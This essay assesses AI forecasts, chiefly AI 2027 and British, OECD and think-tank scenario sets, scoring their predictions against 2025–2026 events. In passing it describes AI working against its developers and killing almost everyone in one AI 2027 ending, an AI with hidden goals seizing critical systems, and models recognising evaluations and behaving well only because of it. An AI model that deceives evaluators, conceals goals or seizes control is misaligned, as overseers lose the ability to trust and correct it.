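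In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. AI takes over much of its coding in early 2026. In mid-2026, the Chinese government combines its companies' AI work to catch up. In 2027 OpenBrain's systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence, and late in the year its staff find evidence that their newest AI is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company continues development and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to systems that people can monitor, and humans stay in control, though power ends up with a small group.

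The authors finished the race ending first, then wrote the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. *AI 2027* follows a single path from 2025 until the endings separate in late 2027, so they show two possible results of one decision but give no alternative account of how fast AI develops.

The authors called the story "one of many possible futures" and also their best guess. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their *mode*, or single most likely year, for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. The difference matters more than it may seem. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the year in which it arrives:

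| Before 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 50% |

A forecast can give 2027 as the most likely year, with a 15% chance, and still have a median at the end of 2030. The forecasts behind AI 2027 had a similar shape. AI 2027 describes an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. The model behind the story gave a median of December 2028, and Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, expected 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline with them, expected reaching such an AI to take about three times as long as the others did. The story alone does not show how much its contributors disagreed.

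### The authors' grades

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the story with events. For each quantity, the graders estimated a pace, where 100% means that the world was moving as fast as the story. They put the overall pace at about 65%. The story's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after the story was published. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027.

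The graders grouped the 15 predictions by subject before averaging them, which gave an overall figure of 65%. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the graders considered less important than the other subjects.

That choice could decide whether the forecast counts as a success. Fye's and Mullins's studies allowed an error of 30% of the horizon. An event that arrives 30% late corresponds to a pace of 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, so the story would pass at 84% and fail at 65% or 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the story again in August and gave a range of 70 to 90%, which still included values on both sides of the 77% threshold.

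The individual results vary much more than the averages.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annual revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
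| OpenBrain's lead over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index, probably more |
| China unites its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Had not happened by August 2026 |

The revenue figure for September 2026 comes from Todd, who ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate AI forecasts of the period. Todd bases this partly on the forecasters' own estimate of the pace, so the ranking is not fully independent.

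The story's forecast is weakest on the length of tasks AI can complete. The AI Futures Project calculated that, on a typical path matching the story, AI would complete programming tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought AI was on track for about six hours. Closing that 20-fold gap would take a little over four doublings, or almost a year and a half at Kokotajlo's spring estimate of one doubling every four months. Revenue ran well ahead of the story while task length fell well behind it, so a single figure for the pace hides large errors in opposite directions.

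Some of the successes were also easy. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would train models on internet text and then teach them to follow a written list of rules, which the graders acknowledged "was already true" at publication. The harder predictions can be compared with those in the survey about 2025. Survey respondents underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about half, while *AI 2027* was only slightly too low for the leading company. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. The revenue comparison is modest evidence that the authors understood demand for AI better than other interested forecasters did, though it covers only one year.

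### The order of events and the causes

The order of events in AI 2027 has so far been more accurate than its dates. Unreliable general-purpose assistants came first, then specialised coding agents that people paid a great deal for, then a sharp increase in automated programming. The August grading called the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", "very on-point", and the next section, "China Wakes Up", "more of a miss". AI 2027 predicted that the Chinese government would pool its companies' computing power as American companies pulled ahead. So far, Chinese models have stayed within several months of American ones without such pooling. As in Wells's book, the predictions about machines have been more accurate than those about how governments would respond.

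AI 2027 also assumed that one company would lead. It uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. A reader of the February grading fairly complained that this made the forecast hard to score, because different companies now lead in different areas. The assumption also affects the plot, because a company with a nine-month lead can slow down more easily than one with a lead of a few weeks. The choice between the two endings would therefore be harder in the real industry than in the story.

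The story's most important causal link is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Until recently there was little direct evidence for it. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Together these figures give the acceleration due to AI:

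1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If they are right, AI progress is ahead of the scenario on the mechanism that matters most, even though it is behind on several measures of capability.

The link between AI and faster research now has real support, but its strength is much less clear. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests were, METR's 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so the acceleration due to AI could be anywhere from 1.08 to 2.5 even if the 80% is right. METR presented the 80% as a guess, and it removed from the public report the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change.

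### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The authors have changed their expectations several times since April 2025. Their forecasts moved later during 2025, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. This milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the two medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the authors expected.

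In August the authors added a simple model that shows how sensitive such dates are. It starts from the *uplift*, the number of times faster programmers work with AI than without it, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The current uplift was disputed. A survey of Anthropic's staff had given an average of 4, which would move the date to September 2027. A METR study had found no more than 1.2, which would move it to May 2029, although METR thought its figure was too low because enthusiasts for AI were less likely to take part. Disagreement about how much AI was helping programmers that summer could alone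 shift the predicted date of their replacement by 20 months.

The forecasters revised their forecasts again in response to METR's November report. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their main model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. Everyone who wrote the new update now expects that a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system that could replace a company's whole research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

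Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, and publishing each change lets others check them. But the changes also show that any one median is a weak basis for planning. A government that planned around the authors' latest date would have slowed its preparations in 2025 and sped them up in 2026. It would have had more to revise than a government that had prepared for any date from 2027 to the early 2030s.

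### Does a concrete story help or mislead?

Alexander argues that a detailed story will help people recognise a fateful decision when they face it. In a post about *AI 2027*, he imagined researchers debating whether to let AI systems reason in "neuralese", a form of thought that humans can't read, and hoped they would remember that this choice doomed humanity in the story. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the hope is specific enough that someone could look for evidence of it.

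Better evidence supports the related defence that concrete claims expose the assumptions behind them. FutureSearch could say exactly which step it thought would take three times as long. When the authors graded their work, they found that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, and that one of their published graphs contained an error. Nobody could have made these corrections to a vague warning about rapid progress.

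Concrete forecasts also made the sceptics' claims easier to check. In October 2025 FutureSearch argued for slower progress, citing a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Asked what was holding back coding agents, Karpathy replied, "Actually making it work." By February 2026 Anthropic's coding agent had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion. This is evidence against the view that the first step towards replacing programmers would be slow, though it doesn't settle when AI will replace them altogether.

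The charge against the story is that readers take it as a prediction, and that its detail makes them more likely to do so. Its authors have met this problem repeatedly. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that news articles had made substantial errors about their views. After the November update, the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) was that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

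Readers had good reason to expect a prediction from *AI 2027*, which has a year in its title and says it aims for accuracy. Kahn and Wiener could at least point out that they had denied predicting anything. *AI 2027* gave up that excuse, which is to its credit because others can hold it to its dates. Its mistake was to leave the later medians out of the main text for seven months. It could have avoided most of the confusion by giving the probability of 2027 at the start and adding a second story, perhaps based on FutureSearch's forecast, in which the same events took three times as long.

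Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AI forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" rather than as point estimates to plan around. On that view, governments should plan for *AI 2027* as one contingency, much as a defence ministry prepares for an invasion it considers unlikely, and read it alongside scenarios in which AI develops more slowly or differently. This is a sensible way to use the story, but its authors should still be scored on its accuracy, and they have not asked to be exempt.

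It is unclear whether *AI 2027* has led anyone to make a better decision. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and the AI Futures Project has since published proposals for regulation and a plan called *AI 2040*. Legislators are evidently paying attention, but no one has yet identified a law or company policy that would have been different without the story.

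## AI scenario sets from governments and research institutes

*AI 2027* follows a single path until late 2027. Governments and research institutes have mostly published sets of scenarios instead, usually without saying how likely each one is. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of computing papers using scenarios to explore new technologies rose from an average of two a year in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024. The review identified five aims, such as anticipating risks and learning what users want, but none was to check whether earlier scenarios had come true.

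### Britain's scenarios of 2023

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, quickly wrote five scenarios to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how a team built them with advice from more than 70 experts.

1. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
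2. For each heading, it described two extreme outcomes for 2030. Capability, for example, ran from systems that only answer requests under human oversight to an early artificial general intelligence (AGI) that sets its own goals.
3. Two extremes under each of five headings give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team removed those it thought implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13, and the team kept five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting".
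5. The team wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high) under every heading.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source agents cause accidents and attacks | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Narrow systems replace workers, and the public protests | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
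| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, much crime | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | One company has something close to AGI | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Slow progress, and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science assumed no new British policies, so that officials could test their own ideas against each scenario. Parson had worried that scenario writers who refuse to give probabilities would leave out catastrophes. GO-Science instead kept the dangers and deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

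GO-Science gave no probabilities for the five scenarios, though it called some more radical "wildcards" possible but not likely by 2030. One was superintelligence, an AI that improves itself until it exceeds every human at every task.

How much of the option space the set covers depends on how broadly one reads it. Five headings with five scores each allow 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations, and the five scenarios make up 0.16% of them. But GO-Science adds that the real future will probably contain elements of all the scenarios. If a reader may combine the headings freely, using any score between the lowest and the highest in the table, the set covers 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3, or 1,500, combinations, which is 48%. A reader who wants to credit the set with covering the outcome can choose this second reading, which includes 300 times as many combinations as the first. These percentages are shares of the combinations,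 not probabilities, and most of the combinations may be very unlikely.

### Turning points for 2025

GO-Science also listed events of 2025 that could have led to each scenario. These 15 turning points are the closest thing in the set to warning signs. Some are too vague to score, such as competition between companies producing more capable systems. The table has a more specific turning point from each scenario. Some of the outcomes come from GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the set.

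| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts supplies of advanced chips | Did not happen |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes companies towards narrow systems | The leading companies kept building general ones |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states' AI products sell worldwide because they are cheap and advanced | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained system in January 2025, and China came to lead in open models |
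| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new architecture calms fears that progress is slowing | Companies made large gains by training models to reason before answering, without a new architecture |
| AI Disappoints | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

The third row is the best result because it has the right kind of country, the right selling point and the right year. However, GO-Science dated the document January 2024 but published it in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's release. Outsiders have to trust that nobody edited the passage in between, though there is no sign that anyone did.

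An official could not have used the turning points to tell which future was coming, because they pointed to different scenarios. DeepSeek pointed to the "Wild West", in which AI is only moderately capable in 2030, while the gains from reasoning pointed to "Knife's Edge", in which it is close to AGI. Low-cost Chinese AI was a poor indicator because it is compatible with almost any level of capability.

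### What changed in the 2026 update

GO-Science kept the same method for its June 2026 update but added job losses as a sixth heading. It arranged the five new scenarios along three paths for AI capability.

| Scenario | AI compared with people by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations give AI much autonomy, and disruption is limited |
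| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open models nearly match closed ones, and attackers gain most |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Workers adapt, and allies agree safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Two American companies dominate, and many office workers lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An AI with hidden goals controls critical systems |

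GO-Science excluded estimates of likelihood from the scope of the work. It advises officials to ask what they would need to monitor to tell which future they were heading for, but leaves them to identify the signs.

AI is more advanced at both ends of the later set's range. In AI Disappoints, from the first set, systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning. In Slow Burn, its nearest successor, they write nearly all code and beat experts at cybersecurity. At the top, something very like the first set's superintelligence wildcard became a main scenario, Take-Off. A range should normally shrink as its deadline approaches, because some possibilities drop out. Raising the bottom fits that pattern, but raising the top as well suggests that very fast progress received too little attention in the first set.

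Even the middle path may be slow. GO-Science describes it as a continuation of current trends, and in it AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. It also cites measurements by METR, in which the length of software task that AI could complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. Elsewhere GO-Science gives the doubling time as seven months. If a working month is 160 hours, the remaining distance is:

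log₂(160 ÷ 12) = 3.7 doublings

AI would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, and in early 2027 at three months per doubling. GO-Science warns that METR's measure covers software, allows a 50% failure rate and leaves out messier work, so AI should reach month-long tasks later in most office jobs. But an official who reads "AI progress continues" may not realise how much slowing the scenario already allows for.

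### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

The OECD's scenarios vary along just one dimension, the pace of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, with variations on each, and treats all four classes as plausible. According to The Northlines, if progress stalls, AI can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it still makes things up and needs detailed instructions and checking.

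Progress has to do one of these four things, so the set deserves no credit for covering every outcome. Only the description of AI in each future can be right or wrong. Progress Stalls, in which capabilities stay largely as they were, already looks untenable, because OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem seven months after the paper appeared.

The OECD and British sets have similar ranges, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the sets were fully independent. GO-Science thanks Hobbs for advice on its update, and experts who consult one another can make the same errors, as RAND's panels did in 1964.

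The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, differ along two dimensions, the pace of progress and whether a few organisations or many control development (Wolf 2025, *Advanced AI Futures*). The think tank chose these scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking, much as GO-Science wanted its own to be interesting. That is a sensible way to start a discussion, but the most interesting scenarios may not cover the widest range of possibilities.

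One of the five makes claims about 2026 that people can now check. In "Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, a shortage of data limits progress and American investment stalls. The last claim was clearly wrong. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest public offering on record. This error hardly counts against the set, because other scenarios in it describe rapid progress. It would count only if the Centre had said how likely Plateau was, and the Centre says its scenarios are "not predictive".

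### Five developments of 2026

The 2023 British set is the oldest of the four and has the most detailed stories, so it is the fairest to test. The table compares it with five developments from 2026.

| Development | In the 2023 set? | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems recognise that people are testing them | Yes, in Knife's Edge | About 2030 |
| AI becomes much better at hacking | Yes, in several scenarios | Late 2020s for the most serious attacks |
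| Millions of people use AI agents | Yes, in Knife's Edge | By 2030 |
| AI solves famous open problems in mathematics | Only as unspecified scientific breakthroughs | Late 2020s |
| Heads of leading AI companies call for a slower pace | No | None |

The first row is the most impressive. In Knife's Edge, evaluators cannot tell whether a system is safe or is behaving well because it recognises the test. GO-Science placed this problem around 2030, in a system that its makers call AGI. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in a test of this kind in 96% of cases. The scenario's date was about four years too late, but it gave officials a specific problem to work on long before the problem became common.

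GO-Science was right about the danger of hacking but largely wrong about where it would come from. In its scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, the worst attacks come from open-source agents, while the big companies' products remain fairly well controlled. In 2026 the strongest known hacking abilities were in the companies' own models, which a government that had prepared only for open-source developers would have overlooked. Anthropic restricted one of these models in April because of its hacking abilities, and in December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

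In all five scenarios of the 2026 update, AI outperforms experts at cybersecurity by 2030. Wack would have called this a predetermined element. It is in effect a single prediction, and adding more scenarios that share it would not make it more likely to be correct.

AI agents may be arriving early. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent within about six weeks. That is far from the Knife's Edge scenario, in which most people have an advanced assistant, but the scenario's end date is four years away.

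GO-Science's 2023 scenarios did not anticipate AI's progress in mathematics. GO-Science mentioned mathematics only as something that models could do to a limited extent, and none of the five stories refers to it. The update corrected this in two scenarios, in which AI far outperforms experts in mathematics by 2030, but OpenAI's proof came three months after the update. The proof is also hard to reconcile with the two slower scenarios, in which AI still struggles to produce new insights at the end of the decade.

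None of GO-Science's scenarios has the heads of the leading AI companies asking to slow down. The 2023 document mentions "many voices in favour of slowing down" and describes that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the companies in its scenarios mostly compete. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. GO-Science's rule against including new government policies does not explain the omission, because companies can call for a slowdown without any government acting. The omission matters because a minister would negotiate differently with companies that want limits than with companies that resist them. *AI 2027* came closer with its slowdown ending, in which one company holds back.

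A different choice of five developments could make the set look better or worse. These five somewhat favour GO-Science, because at least three are problems its experts were already worried about in 2023.

### How a health department chose its own weights

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set for its own planning, and GO-Science presents this as a model for others. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It extended each further into the future and asked what it would mean for patients, staff and fairness. Interviews with clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry then tested whether the scenarios were credible.

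GO-Science declined to say how likely any scenario was, and the department dropped the two slow ones on the grounds that the other three would test its policies hardest. That is defensible, but a health service could also go wrong by counting on AI that arrives late. In Slow Burn, few organisations in sensitive fields such as healthcare trust AI with much. A plan that relies on AI to make up for staff shortages could do badly in that scenario, and the department would not learn this from the three it kept.

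GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and often ask for them. It does not name any policy that changed as a result.

### RAND's advice on using AGI forecasts

The review by Sarma and colleagues, which RAND published in April 2026, gives four arguments for using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

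- **The methods have little record.** Sarma and colleagues point out that few AGI forecasts have come due, so nobody can check calibration. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. One small study of old predictions found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever anyone asked them.
- **More information has not produced agreement.** People with similar training in the same organisation look at the same data and reach very different conclusions.
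- **A probability alone does not tell anyone what to do.** A 20% chance of an event says nothing about whether a policy would change that chance. Officials need conditional forecasts, such as how the date would move under a different investment policy.
- **Other planners manage without agreed odds.** The model is defence planning for a war over Taiwan.

The third argument is the strongest, but it supports asking forecasters better questions rather than discarding their numbers. Sarma and colleagues largely accept this. They think some inputs, such as trends in computing power, have predictive value, and they recommend more forecasts of intermediate milestones.

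They also want officials to agree in advance on events that would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous system can cause harm before many people use it. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible. For comparison, the gains from electrifying American factories took two to four decades to appear across the sector, although software can spread much faster.

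The triggers are more useful than a general instruction to monitor events, but neither is precise enough to use yet. The first has no success rate, and an AI may finish a long project half the time years before it does so reliably. The second does not say what the half is half of. To see the difficulty, suppose AI does a share *f* of the research instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of:

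1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

METR's figures for Anthropic imply a 1.72-fold acceleration, which gives an *f* of 42%, just below the trigger. But the plausible range around that acceleration gives an *f* anywhere from 7% to 60%. The calculation also ignores computing power, which affects the pace of research. An official therefore could not say whether the trigger had already been reached.

Sarma and colleagues recognise part of the problem and ask AI companies to develop standard internal measures. They expect that companies may be reluctant to share the results because of competition and fear of regulation.

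### What giving up probabilities would cost

Officials often need to know only whether a probability is above some threshold, as with the choice between the hedged and forecast-tuned plans. If a £1 million precaution would prevent £20 million of losses from an AI take-off, the threshold is 5%, so an official who puts the chance of a take-off at 10% and one who puts it at 40% should both approve the precaution. If it would prevent only £4 million, the threshold is 25%, and only the second official should approve it. RAND's advice therefore works well for contingency plans and much less well for expensive commitments, such as retraining a large part of the workforce.

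Without probabilities, it is also harder to learn who was right. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. After OpenAI's proof, those forecasts have logarithmic scores of −0.21 and −1.20. One question proves little about anyone's judgement, but a few dozen would begin to show whose forecasts deserve attention. No such record is possible for the British and OECD sets, because no outcome would lower their score.

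Many of the numbers are poor, as the conflicting dates from the survey of AI researchers showed. That is a good reason to give a range and explain what it depends on, but it does not follow that readers will manage better without numbers, as the health department's choice suggests.

Some groups have tried to combine scenarios with predictions. For *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, brought together professional forecasters and subject experts soon after the 2023 open letter. Participants started from several plausible AI futures and attached probabilities to questions about them, to find out which policies would most reduce the risk from AI with harmful goals. The project shows that scenario writers can give probabilities, but it doesn't show that those probabilities are accurate.

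### Forecasts that change the future

Sarma and colleagues list reflexivity, the tendency of forecasts to shape what they predict, as one limit of current methods. They say influential models of AI progress already affect investment. An early date for AGI makes a better story, so investors in AI companies may also have a reason to distort prediction markets, in which prices serve as probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

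Suppose investors respond to a published chance of AGI by 2030, so that the true chance is 20% plus half the published figure. Publishing 20% raises the true chance to 30%, so the forecast is too low. Publishing 40% makes the true chance 40%, so that forecast is accurate. An alarming forecast can also lower the chance, if governments respond by slowing development. In either case, an accurate forecast may exist, but the forecaster has to know how people will react to it.

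A scenario can influence events even without a probability attached. For example, a vivid story about an arms race could persuade a government to join one. This influence also makes scenarios harder to judge afterwards. If ministers read Take-Off and prevent the events it describes, its authors have succeeded, but the outcome looks the same as if they had guessed badly. To tell the difference, an evaluator would need evidence of what the ministers did and why.

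### RAND's crisis games

Role-playing exercises require participants to make decisions. In 2024 RAND ran a series of "Day After" games about AGI, in which players act as senior officials responding to a crisis. Sarma and colleagues report that the players' recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

This finding is useful because officials in a real crisis could have the same argument without noticing. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or closely related ideas. One requires AI that can do most economically valuable work, and another requires AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A minister using the first definition might want new tests for AI systems, while a colleague using the second might want a plan for the whole economy.

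Such games can reveal misunderstandings and missing plans, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do. Players know that nobody will suffer for their mistakes, and the organisers decide what news they receive. The finding about time also has two possible explanations. Believing they had little time may have led players to choose different policies, or players who already favoured drastic action may have been quicker to believe that time was short.

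CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* summarises a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 Canadian security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed possible futures. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so outsiders cannot check whether the workshop changed anyone's advice.

RAND could distinguish between the two explanations by giving every group the same crisis and the same definition of AGI, then randomly assigning each group either six months or five years. If the recommendations still differed, the time available would be the cause.
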